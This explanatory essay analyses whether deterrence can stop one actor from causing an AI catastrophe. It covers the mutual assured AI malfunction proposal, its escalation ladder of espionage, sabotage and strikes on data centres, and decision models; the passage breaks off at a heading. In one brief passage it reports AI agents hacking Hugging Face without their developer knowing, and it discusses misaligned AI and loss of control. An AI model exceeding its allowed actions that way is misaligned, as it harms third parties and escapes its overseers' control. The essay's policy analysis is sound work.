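# Can deterrence stop a single actor from causing an AI catastrophe?

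## Why one actor can be enough, and what a threat changes

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making its expected result worse for whoever takes it. Courts use it against crime, and the United States and the Soviet Union built their nuclear strategies around it during the Cold War. More recently it has entered the debate over advanced AI, where the worry is that one government, company or individual could cause harm that everyone else would suffer, such as an engineered pandemic, a collapse of power grids, or a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the best-known proposal, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rival states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Judging such proposals is easier with an understanding of why a single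 actor can be enough to cause the harm and when a threat could interrupt it.

### When the least careful actor sets the outcome

Most shared efforts add up. If ten towns pay equally into a flood fund and one stops paying, the fund shrinks by a tenth. Other shared goods depend on the weakest contribution. If ten laboratories hold samples of the same dangerous virus and nine have excellent containment, the public is still only about as safe as the tenth laboratory makes it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced this as the weakest-link rule in 1983. In a correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), he wrote it as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution to a shared good and X is the amount everybody gets. When contributions add up, as in the flood fund, X is their sum.

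Hirshleifer also worked out how two people would behave under the rule. Neither gains by giving more than the other, so each matches the other up to the amount he thinks worth giving. Both end up giving what the less willing person chooses, which is below the efficient level. A careful AI developer with a reckless competitor has much the same problem. Its own extra care does little for the public, but changing the competitor's behavior through persuasion, payment or threats would help.

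In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting within their borders, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

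His main illustration is a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, no single bomb would end civilization, but among billions of people, hundreds would each want to destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity, and their attacks together would end it. With a self-spreading pathogen, one successful group would be enough if five semi-skilled people could make it in a year and a single release could kill billions.

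Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. His objection is fair against anyone who treats that trend as established, but it bears less on Bostrom's claim, which is about what some future invention might allow. A record showing no increase so far would make the hypothesis less likely but would not rule it out.

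### Counting the actors

Hirshleifer's minimum leaves out how many actors there are, and a short formula brings them in. Let p be the probability that any one actor causes the catastrophe in a given year, and n the number of actors able to cause it. If they act independently, the probability that none of them does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

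If p is 1% a year, the chance that at least one actor causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 9.6% with ten actors (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Risk accumulates over years the same way it does across actors, so the chance for ten actors over ten years is also about 63%. To keep the yearly total at 1% with a hundred actors, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.01%.

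The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this formula to people who might end civilization with engineered organisms. His p covers every cause, intended or not, from hatred to ineptitude. As a proxy for n, he used the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. With that many capable people, civilization would have an even chance of lasting a century if each person had about a 1 in 26 million chance per year of ending it. The head count is crude, because publishing on genetic techniques takes far less ability than making and releasing such an organism. Sotos himself notes that good defences would shrink n considerably.

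Actors also differ in how likely they are to act, so *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) multiplies together each group's own chance of not acting. An actor ten times as likely to act as the others then adds about as much risk as ten of them. Sotos points out that one capable actor who is certain to act makes the catastrophe certain, and in that case the formula agrees with the weakest-link rule.

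### What a threat adds

Sotos treats p as a fixed number for each actor. Once other people can respond, it stops being fixed. Harm now requires that the actor has the capability, that it proceeds despite the response it expects, and that nobody stops it in time. For a single actor:

p = P(capable) × P(proceeds, given the capability and the expected response) × P(nobody stops it, given that it proceeds).

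Suppose, for illustration, that each capable actor has a 1% chance a year of proceeding and that nothing would stop it. If a threat deters half of those who would have tried, and countermeasures defeat half of the remaining attempts, each actor's yearly risk falls to 0.25%. The total yearly risk falls from 9.6% to about 2.5% for ten actors and from 63% to about 22% for a hundred, a large improvement that still leaves an alarming risk.

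The two halvings in that example correspond to an old distinction in strategy. Lawrence Freedman's *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) describes deterrence as persuading an actor not to take a specified step by convincing it that the likely costs exceed the anticipated gains. Freedman credits Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) with distinguishing two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as a good vault does with bank robbery. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that apply even if the action succeeds, as a prison sentence does. Sabotaging a rival's AI project so that it fails is denial, and imposing economic sanctions on the rival for finishing it is punishment.

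Denial discourages an attempt by making failure more likely, and the obstacle remains if someone tries anyway. Punishment, by contrast, works only by influencing the actor's decision, so someone who does not believe the threat or does not mind the punishment is as dangerous as before.

Either kind requires a lot from the party making the threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, lists the conditions. The deterrer needs a red line, meaning an act or threshold that triggers the response, and the other side must be unable to reach the unwanted result without crossing it. The deterrer must have told the other side clearly where the line is, and must be able to see when it is crossed. It must also be able and willing to respond, and the other side must believe that it is both. The other side must stand to lose more from the response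 than it hopes to gain, and it must weigh losses against gains, though it need not do so perfectly. Even when all these conditions seem to hold, success is hard to prove because, as Freedman observes, a rival who does nothing may never have intended to act.

Threats also break the assumption behind 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ that actors behave independently. A state may race or attack, rather than wait, if it believes its rival is about to pull ahead, and may hold back if it expects its rival to do so. A new way of hiding a project may defeat the threat against everyone who learns of it. Bostrom also expects a destructive act to become more tempting once somebody has shown that it can be done.

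The total risk depends on how often the actors would act in the same year. With ten actors at a 1% yearly risk each, the total is 1% if all ten would act in exactly the same circumstances, and 10% if no two would ever act in the same year. For a hundred actors, the range is 1% to 100%. Deterrence also changes the individual risks, and can raise them as well as lower them, because a frightened actor may hurry. The figures of 9.6% and 63% show how quickly risk can build up as actors are added, but they are poor estimates for a handful of governments that watch each other closely.

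### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear strategy is the most developed case of actors whose choices depend on each other in this way. Freedman recounts that in the mid-1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed that a well-designed first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave the opponent unable to retaliate, so a large arsenal did not guarantee safety. A country needed a secure second strike, the ability to absorb an attack and still hit back, which submarines carrying ballistic missiles eventually provided. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both sides have this ability, and each could destroy the other even after being attacked first. MAD is a very pure form of deterrence by punishment, since neither side can prevent the other's attack, only make it suicidal.

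When second strikes are not secure, fear alone can start a war. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would have known that only the side that struck first would come through fairly well. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, he argues that mutual fear could then set off a dash to all-out war. Strategists call the absence of this pressure to strike first "crisis stability".

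A preventive attack differs from a deterrent threat, although both may rely on the same bombers or hackers. The attacker strikes to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability, because it does not trust deterrence to work once the rival has it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Deterrence succeeds when nobody carries out the threat, whereas a preventive attack means that deterrence has failed or that nobody tried it.

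### What a state might be bidding for

These arguments centre on superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at a hundred times human pace. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. People still direct AI research today, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of this feedback loop are already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

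States might pursue such a process to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Most of the suggested mechanisms would undermine a rival's ability to strike back. A superintelligent system might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through, and MAD would then no longer protect the side without such a system. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks states could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He may be right, but deterrence depends as much on what governments believe as on what is true. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

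### Three cases

Deterrence theory best fits a deliberate bid by a state, because the state chooses to make the bid and has territory, wealth and a future to lose. The bid may still end in an accident. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. A threat could still influence their decision because, although they don't want the catastrophe, they knowingly choose to risk it.

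A threat can do less to prevent an unintended release, because nobody chooses the harm and the people responsible may not know they are running the risk. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. AI has also had smaller surprises. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know it was happening. A threat can affect such events only beforehand, by changing how careful developers are or whether they start the project at all.

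Threats may not reach some actors, who may be anonymous, have nothing that others can hold at risk, or welcome their own destruction. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might also be such an actor if it gives no weight to what people can threaten. For sufficiently destructive technologies, Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against such actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught, and a few of them can account for most of the total risk. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They rely on threats to constrain the intentions of states, but for terrorists they propose restricting access to AI chips and dangerous models, which makes terrorists less likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe but doesn't change their motives.

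## The proposal: mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued against a 2024 plan for the United States to launch a new Manhattan Project, reach superintelligence first and use its monopoly to dictate terms to other countries. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that China had nearly caught up, so nobody could count on a large American lead. He also said that the project could not stay secret, because satellites would spot the data centre and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing, and that rivals would treat it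 as a grave provocation.

### The argument

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider what would happen if one state built superintelligence and kept control of it. They worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly new ones would keep coming, because a state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could field breakthroughs faster than anyone else could answer them. They argue that promises would not help. For example, an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful use would not comfort Russia.

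Now suppose the state builds the system and loses control of it. That endangers everyone, including the builder's allies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents the two cases as a dilemma, and a line of algebra shows why it matters. If q is the probability that the builder keeps control, D is what a rival loses in that case, and C is what the rival loses if control fails, the rival's expected loss is

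qD + (1 − q)C.

If D and C are both enormous, so is the total, whatever the value of q. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence and still agree that someone else's project has to stop. Better safety engineering raises q, but that does little for a rival that fears domination. Giving the rival a share of the control or the benefits would reduce D. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that states might accept a project on such terms, but only much later.

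Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a state threatened by an AI project to disable it, or at least threaten to, because frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres, a fragile chip supply chain and companies with weak security. (How much sabotage could achieve is a separate question.) A government that foresees this will expect to lose its investment before the project succeeds, so it won't attempt it. Hendrycks says competition would continue elsewhere, such as in robotics, chips and drones.

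The argument assumes that a lead in AI can become decisive. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt this because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into a gap that no rival could close. This forecast may be wrong, but the argument depends only on governments taking the possibility seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja think no state can base its security on the hope that the AI companies planning for a recursion are mistaken.

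The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, but a state that carried out this threat would be attacking preventively, before its rival finished building the AI, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even when nobody can prove who was behind the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project discourages a state, whoever causes the loss.

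### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder with five rungs.

The first rung is espionage, which does no damage but lets a government learn whether a rival is preparing a recursion. Every higher rung depends on that knowledge. States need little encouragement, because their intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology. Hendrycks thinks American AI companies are "basically an open book" to China, and he wants the United States to learn more about AI projects abroad.

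The second rung is covert sabotage, which degrades the training of a new model without an open attack. It delays the victim's project, and because the attacker can deny it, the victim's government is under less pressure to respond in public. But the secrecy also makes sabotage a poor warning, because engineers who blame a software fault for a failed training run may lose some weeks of work without learning anything about their rival's resolve.

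An overt cyberattack on a data centre, or on the power plant that supplies it, leaves the victim in no doubt that somebody objects strongly enough to act openly. The victim may also feel compelled to respond, particularly if the power plant serves a city as well.

Physical strikes on data centres are the fourth rung. They could kill people on another state's territory, which most governments would treat as an act of war. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless", because a state could stop a project by cutting its power. Strikes remain on the ladder in case all milder measures fail.

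The highest level of escalation is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI. The strategy then changes from denial to punishment, and the conflict can escalate like any other between major powers.

The lower rungs let a state show that it is serious without starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja see value in escalating gradually even against a rival determined to build superintelligence at any cost, because each step signals more alarm and makes the rival spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, they say, other states will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. This last inference is too quick, because a state whose data centres have just been attacked has good reason to protect them whatever it plans to do with the AI it develops there.

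### Keeping the standoff stable

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that, if nothing is done, these incentives will lead frightened states to sabotage each other without agreed rules, guessing at each other's limits. Much of its advice is about how to avoid that outcome.

They want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance and to reserve the severe rungs for especially dangerous activities, above all a recursion. A government would then know which methods could provoke an attack and could choose others. Critics doubt that anyone can draw the red line clearly enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, the other side will learn from the early rungs that it has gone too far.

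"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends building data centres far from cities. Hendrycks takes the idea from nuclear strategy, where planners came to prefer aiming at military bases over cities. If a data centre shares its power supply with a large population, disabling it means blacking out homes and hospitals. An attacker could disable a remote site with its own power supply and do less harm to anyone else, which makes the threat more believable and the aftermath easier to contain.

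The advice against fortification is stranger, because it asks states to leave expensive projects open to attack. If an owner starts burying or heavily defending a data centre, rivals may conclude that it means to proceed whatever they think, and may strike before the work is complete. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to secrecy. He argued that protecting AI companies against a superpower's spies would take years, make the companies less competitive and probably make matters less stable. His precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The treaty is a discouraging model of durable trust, because the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

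Inspections would replace some of this spying with agreed access. Proposals include verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, which might confirm what a project is doing without exposing everything else on its computers. Joint off-switches would go further by letting several states share the power to halt a dangerous project. If any state could use the switch alone, each would have strong protection against the others, but could also shut down computing that their economies relied on. If every state had to consent, any of them could keep its own project running by refusing.

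The closest legislative proposal in the United States is purely domestic. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Lieu's office. Such a law might help with an accident, but it would not reassure Beijing about a system that was working as Washington intended.

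### A temporary arrangement, and a separate plan for terrorists

The simplest version of the standoff needs no treaty. States would watch each other and rely on threats they can already make. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this will hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement with proper verification and enforcement. They don't think governments will quickly accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage would give them one. It would also help enforce an agreement, which matters because a wary state is unlikely to halt its own work unless it can detect and stop cheating.

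The vulnerability described in the proposal is that of the present generation of data centres and companies. Protecting them would take a lot of time and money but would be possible, which is another reason to want something better.

Deterrence is only one of the paper's three parts. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips outside Taiwan. Hendrycks's discussion of biological weapons shows why the paper does not rely on threats alone. He told Frazier and colleagues that an AI system with expert knowledge of virology would probably not provoke one superpower to sabotage another, because it would not overturn the balance between them, as a way of finding submarines might. Such a system would mainly help "rogue actors", his term for terrorists and others who are imprudent or do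 not care about their own survival.

Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips and preventing smuggling, guarding model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained AI system), and building safeguards into the models. The United States and China could cooperate on this even while threatening each other's largest AI projects, because neither benefits if terrorists acquire a pathogen.

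The two parts of the plan conflict over security. The Center for AI Safety wants companies to protect model weights like classified intelligence, while Hendrycks does not want security so tight that a superpower's spies cannot get through. Both aims are achievable only if security can stop a criminal group and still let a major government see what it needs to. That balance is hard to strike, and a careless company could end up with too little security, which is the more dangerous mistake.

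### Is it a description or a recommendation?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that states with advanced AI are already in this standoff. They separately claim that these states should preserve and stabilise it.

The descriptive claim has varied in strength. The paper says MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. A TIME article announcing the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said only that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic and that it would become the default as nations recognized the possibility. Later the same month, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not think the idea was on China's radar.

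His caution fits the evidence better. For MAIM to work, states must be vulnerable to sabotage and also expect it. In March 2025 the data centres may well have been vulnerable, but if Chinese leaders had not thought about the threat, it was not deterring them. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja assumed that Chinese analysts understood the stakes as well as American ones did. That is plausible, but they offered no direct evidence for it, and a government preparing covert sabotage would be unlikely to reveal its plans.

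The recommendation needs a separate defence, because a government that fully accepted the description might still conclude that it should bury its data centres and tighten security as fast as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a hidden, fortified race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation, so it is less dangerous for rivals to remain exposed to each other. A reader could also favour remote data centres and inspections while doubting that deterrence is working yet.

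Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object on moral grounds that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and its rivals are defending themselves. They expect opinion to shift as governments grasp what is at stake, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is persuasive if a state really is seeking dominance, but weaker if a company starts a recursion to sell better products and its government has not decided what, if anything, to do with the result. The rival may be just as frightened in that case, but the people it attacks have not chosen to threaten it.

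### An earlier call for airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed attacking data centres before Hendrycks and his co-authors did. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed it.

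Yudkowsky's airstrikes would enforce a common rule, which he wants because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it. He is concerned almost entirely with C in the formula above. MAIM can begin without a treaty, and it rests as much on D, the fear that a rival will succeed, as on C. It would also let states develop powerful AI as long as they did not bid for dominance. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out his broader case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026.

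### How governments have responded

No government appears to have adopted MAIM publicly or announced that it would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. The best evidence of official interest is Hendrycks's account, though he was promoting his paper and is not a neutral judge of its reception. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had discussed it in Washington, including in the Eisenhower building, which houses White House staff. He said national security officials who already took AI seriously had received it well, while others thought AI was hype. Even if his account is accurate, a good reception in meetings does not show that the government is close to adopting MAIM as policy.

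AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questioned whether states could observe each other's AI progress reliably enough. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* did not fully accept the nuclear parallel and argued that the United States could and should simply stay ahead in AI.

That was close to official American policy at the time. The White House's action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race, primarily with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed at a summit to start talks between their governments on AI, the first such talks under Trump, the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

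The two leaders went further when they met in Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could carry the warnings that a clear escalation ladder requires, or help a government explain that an alarming event was an accident, but it does not set a red line or a penalty for crossing one.

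There are signs of the fear that the argument starts from. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But fear of what American AI might do to power grids or networks falls short of a threat to stop Americans from building it.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This restricts how armed forces use AI, but not what AI either country builds. Inspections and joint off-switches would require much more agreement. That month, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, Euronews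 reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

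## When a threat changes a state's decision

A threat of sabotage works if a state that would otherwise have gone ahead decides not to. A simple model with two states can show how likely and how damaging an attack has to be before that happens. Nobody has measured the real values, so the model uses illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

### A bidder and a rival

One state, the bidder, decides whether to start a project to build superintelligence. It gains G if the project succeeds and loses K, the wasted money and ruined equipment, if an attack stops it. The other state, the rival, attacks with probability a, and an attack stops the project with probability s. An attack also brings the bidder a punishment P, such as sanctions or strikes on other targets, even if it fails. If the bidder doesn't start the project, it gains and loses nothing.

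The project therefore fails with probability a × s. The bidder holds back if its expected gain is smaller than its expected losses:

(1 − as)G < asK + aP.

These are the bidder's own estimates, so a threat, sincere or not, deters the bidder only if the bidder believes it.

Suppose G is 100 and K is 10. Without punishment, the bidder holds back only if a × s exceeds G/(G + K), or about 0.91. If attack and success were equally likely, each would need a probability above 95%. If the bidder instead sees a 70% chance of an attack and a 60% chance that an attack would succeed, the project has a 42% chance of failing. Without punishment, going ahead is still worth about 54 on average. To deter the bidder, P must exceed about 77, more than three quarters of what the bidder hopes to gain from superintelligence.

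The punishment needed changes a good deal with the two probabilities:

| Probability of attack (a) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 217 | 184 | 151 |
| 0.7 | 110 | 77 | 44 |
| 1.0 | 67 | 34 | 1 |

When the bidder doubts that an attack will come, convincing it that one will reduces the necessary punishment more than building better weapons does. Persuasion that raises a from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts the necessary punishment by 107, while better weapons that raise s from 0.3 to 0.6 cut it by 33.

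The rival has its own decision to make. It attacks only if

sL > E,

where L is what it would lose from the bidder's success and E is the expected cost of escalation. L is the sum worked out earlier, qD + (1 − q)C, which covers both domination and loss of control. If L is 100 and s is 0.6, attacking makes sense only if E is below 60.

The two conditions pull against each other. A harsher punishment does more to deter the bidder, but it also gives the bidder more reason to retaliate, which raises E and makes the rival less likely to attack at all. If a rival adds strikes on ports and power stations to its threat, and the bidder's estimate of a drops from 0.7 to 0.4 as a result, the necessary punishment rises from 77 to 184. The rival may end up with a more frightening threat that deters less. (How much escalation real governments would risk is a separate question.)

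### If halting costs as much as sabotage

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND think that a state loses something by holding back, contrary to what we have assumed so far. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because it would lose its programme whether it halted the project itself or a rival wrecked it.

Let H be the cost of halting. The bidder now holds back only if

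(1 − as)G + H < asK + aP.

Suppose the objection is exactly right, so that H and K are both 10. Without punishment, no threat can make halting the better choice. Even if the attack is certain to come and succeed, the bidder loses 10 whether it halts or goes ahead, and any chance that the attack won't come or will fail makes going ahead better. With a at 0.7 and s at 0.6, the punishment has to exceed about 91, instead of 77, to make halting better.

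The objection therefore defeats pure denial whenever the two losses are equal, but often they won't be. A state that never starts keeps its money, and one that halts partway can use its data centres for ordinary AI work, which it could not do after a missile strike. If a state would lose half as much by halting as by being sabotaged, denial alone can deter it, although attacks would have to stop the project more than 95% of the time. The RAND researchers' argument is strongest when the sabotage is mild. A developer can restart a corrupted training run, so its government may lose more by giving up the project than by being sabotaged.

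Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't prevent superintelligence. If the most severe threats apply only to a recursion, even a determined racer has a reason to choose a safer method. Suppose a recursion is worth 100 to the bidder and a slower method 70. Without threats, the bidder chooses the recursion. Now suppose the recursion draws an attack with probability 0.7 and the slower method with probability 0.1, and s is 0.6 for both. The recursion is then worth about 54 and the slower method about 65, even with no punishment, so the bidder still goes ahead but uses the less dangerous method. This is a good answer, provided that the rival can tell the two methods apart and doesn't find the slower one almost as alarming as the recursion.

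Hendrycks and Khoja also count the racer's spending on protection as a benefit, which is more doubtful. Protection that halves s from 0.6 to 0.3 would be worth about 23 to the racer, so it has good reason to buy it, and doing so raises the punishment needed to deter it from 77 to 110. The spending gives the rival some time but weakens its threat. They don't believe that a state would race whatever the consequences if it foresaw the whole response.

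Another way to meet the objection is to make halting more attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If halting earned the bidder a benefit worth 20, such as a share in the results of safer AI projects, the necessary punishment in the original example would fall from 77 to about 48. The benefit replaces nearly 29 units of punishment because the bidder is sure to receive it but would be punished only if the rival attacked. The benefit would replace less punishment if the bidder doubted the promise.

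### Seven conditions

The seven conditions for deterrence mentioned earlier come from a checklist that David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The model includes all of them.

| Condition | Where it enters the model |
|---|---|
| The bidder cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | If there is a way around the line, a is close to zero for anyone who uses it |
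| The deterrer can monitor the red line | A rival cannot attack a project it has not noticed, so poor monitoring lowers a |
| The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | The bidder must know which activities carry a high a and which a low one |
| The deterrer's capability is credible | The bidder's estimate of s, and of how large P could be |
| The deterrer's will is credible | The bidder's estimate of a, which depends on whether it thinks sL exceeds E |
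| The threat's potency exceeds the potential net gains | The whole inequality |
| The bidder responds sufficiently to costs and benefits | The assumption that it compares the two sides of the inequality at all |

Several of these conditions affect a, and their probabilities multiply. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project, a 90% chance of recognizing that it has crossed the line and a 90% chance of being willing to act, then a is only about 0.73. So even a rival that is quite good at each step has roughly the probability used in the example, where denial alone fails by a wide margin.

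Clear communication also matters because a threat has to spare states that comply. Suppose a state that holds back still faces a 20% chance of attack because its rival might misread an innocent project. Holding back then carries some of the same risk as bidding, so the punishment needed to deter the state rises from 77 to 110. An indiscriminate threat can frighten every state without deterring any of them, because complying does not make a state safe.

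Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets the sixth condition. He expects sabotage to delay a project and add to its costs, which seems a weak threat against a government that believes it could win permanent security or suffer permanent subjugation. If a successful attack leaves the bidder with half of G, because the bidder still finishes the project eventually, the necessary punishment is about 107. A delay would be worth more to the rival if it made the bidder lose its lead, because little of G might then remain. The value of a delay therefore depends on how long it lasts compared with the bidder's lead.

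Even effective sabotage may fail to deter a state if G is large enough. With K still at 10, raising G from 100 to 1,000 raises the required probability of failure from 91% to 99%. If leaders think the gain is practically unlimited, no realistic chance of sabotage is enough, and deterrence has to come from punishment. Abecassis thinks this change would be dangerous, since strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation.

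However, the bid may be less tempting than its expected value suggests. Suppose the punishment is 50, well below the 77 that the inequality requires. The bid is still worth about 19 on average, but the bidder has a 42% chance of losing its project, being punished and ending up 60 worse off than if it had done nothing. A cautious government could reasonably decline to bid. Abecassis accepts that states are often risk-averse and that this helps the case for MAIM.

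He also gives reasons why caution might fail. Leaders who think a crisis is coming may take risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the work on AI, so a government can join the race simply by leaving them alone, and it may fear that interfering would end its chance of winning. Such a government has to decide to hold back, so a threat must persuade it to confront its own companies, which is harder than persuading it not to begin.

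### Punishing a state that has already won

In the inequality, the bidder is assumed to suffer the punishment even if the attack fails to stop its project. That assumption is reasonable for sanctions against an ordinary state, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore sanctions or force its rivals to lift them.

Under MAD, the victim of a nuclear attack can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race whose losers also suffer if the winner's AI is misaligned, argues that no comparable second strike would be possible against a state whose AI served it faithfully and dominated every domain. If the rival can punish the bidder only when the sabotage succeeds, the punishment in the example must exceed about 128 rather than 77. Any punishment meant to apply after a successful bid must be one the winner could not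 undo.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) makes an unusual suggestion about who might impose the punishment. It proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by defecting should suffer a punishment more than proportionate to that advantage. The agreement would tell a future superintelligence how to remedy the defection that created it. Under the model, the punishment has to exceed the gain if it might not be applied. With a 70% chance of being applied, a punishment equal to a gain of 100 leaves the defector 30 ahead on average, and it would have to exceed about 143 to make defecting unprofitable. But the punishment would depend on a system built by the defector, which has a strong reason to build one that ignores the agreement, though a defector unsure of managing this might still fear the punishment.

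### When both states are bidding

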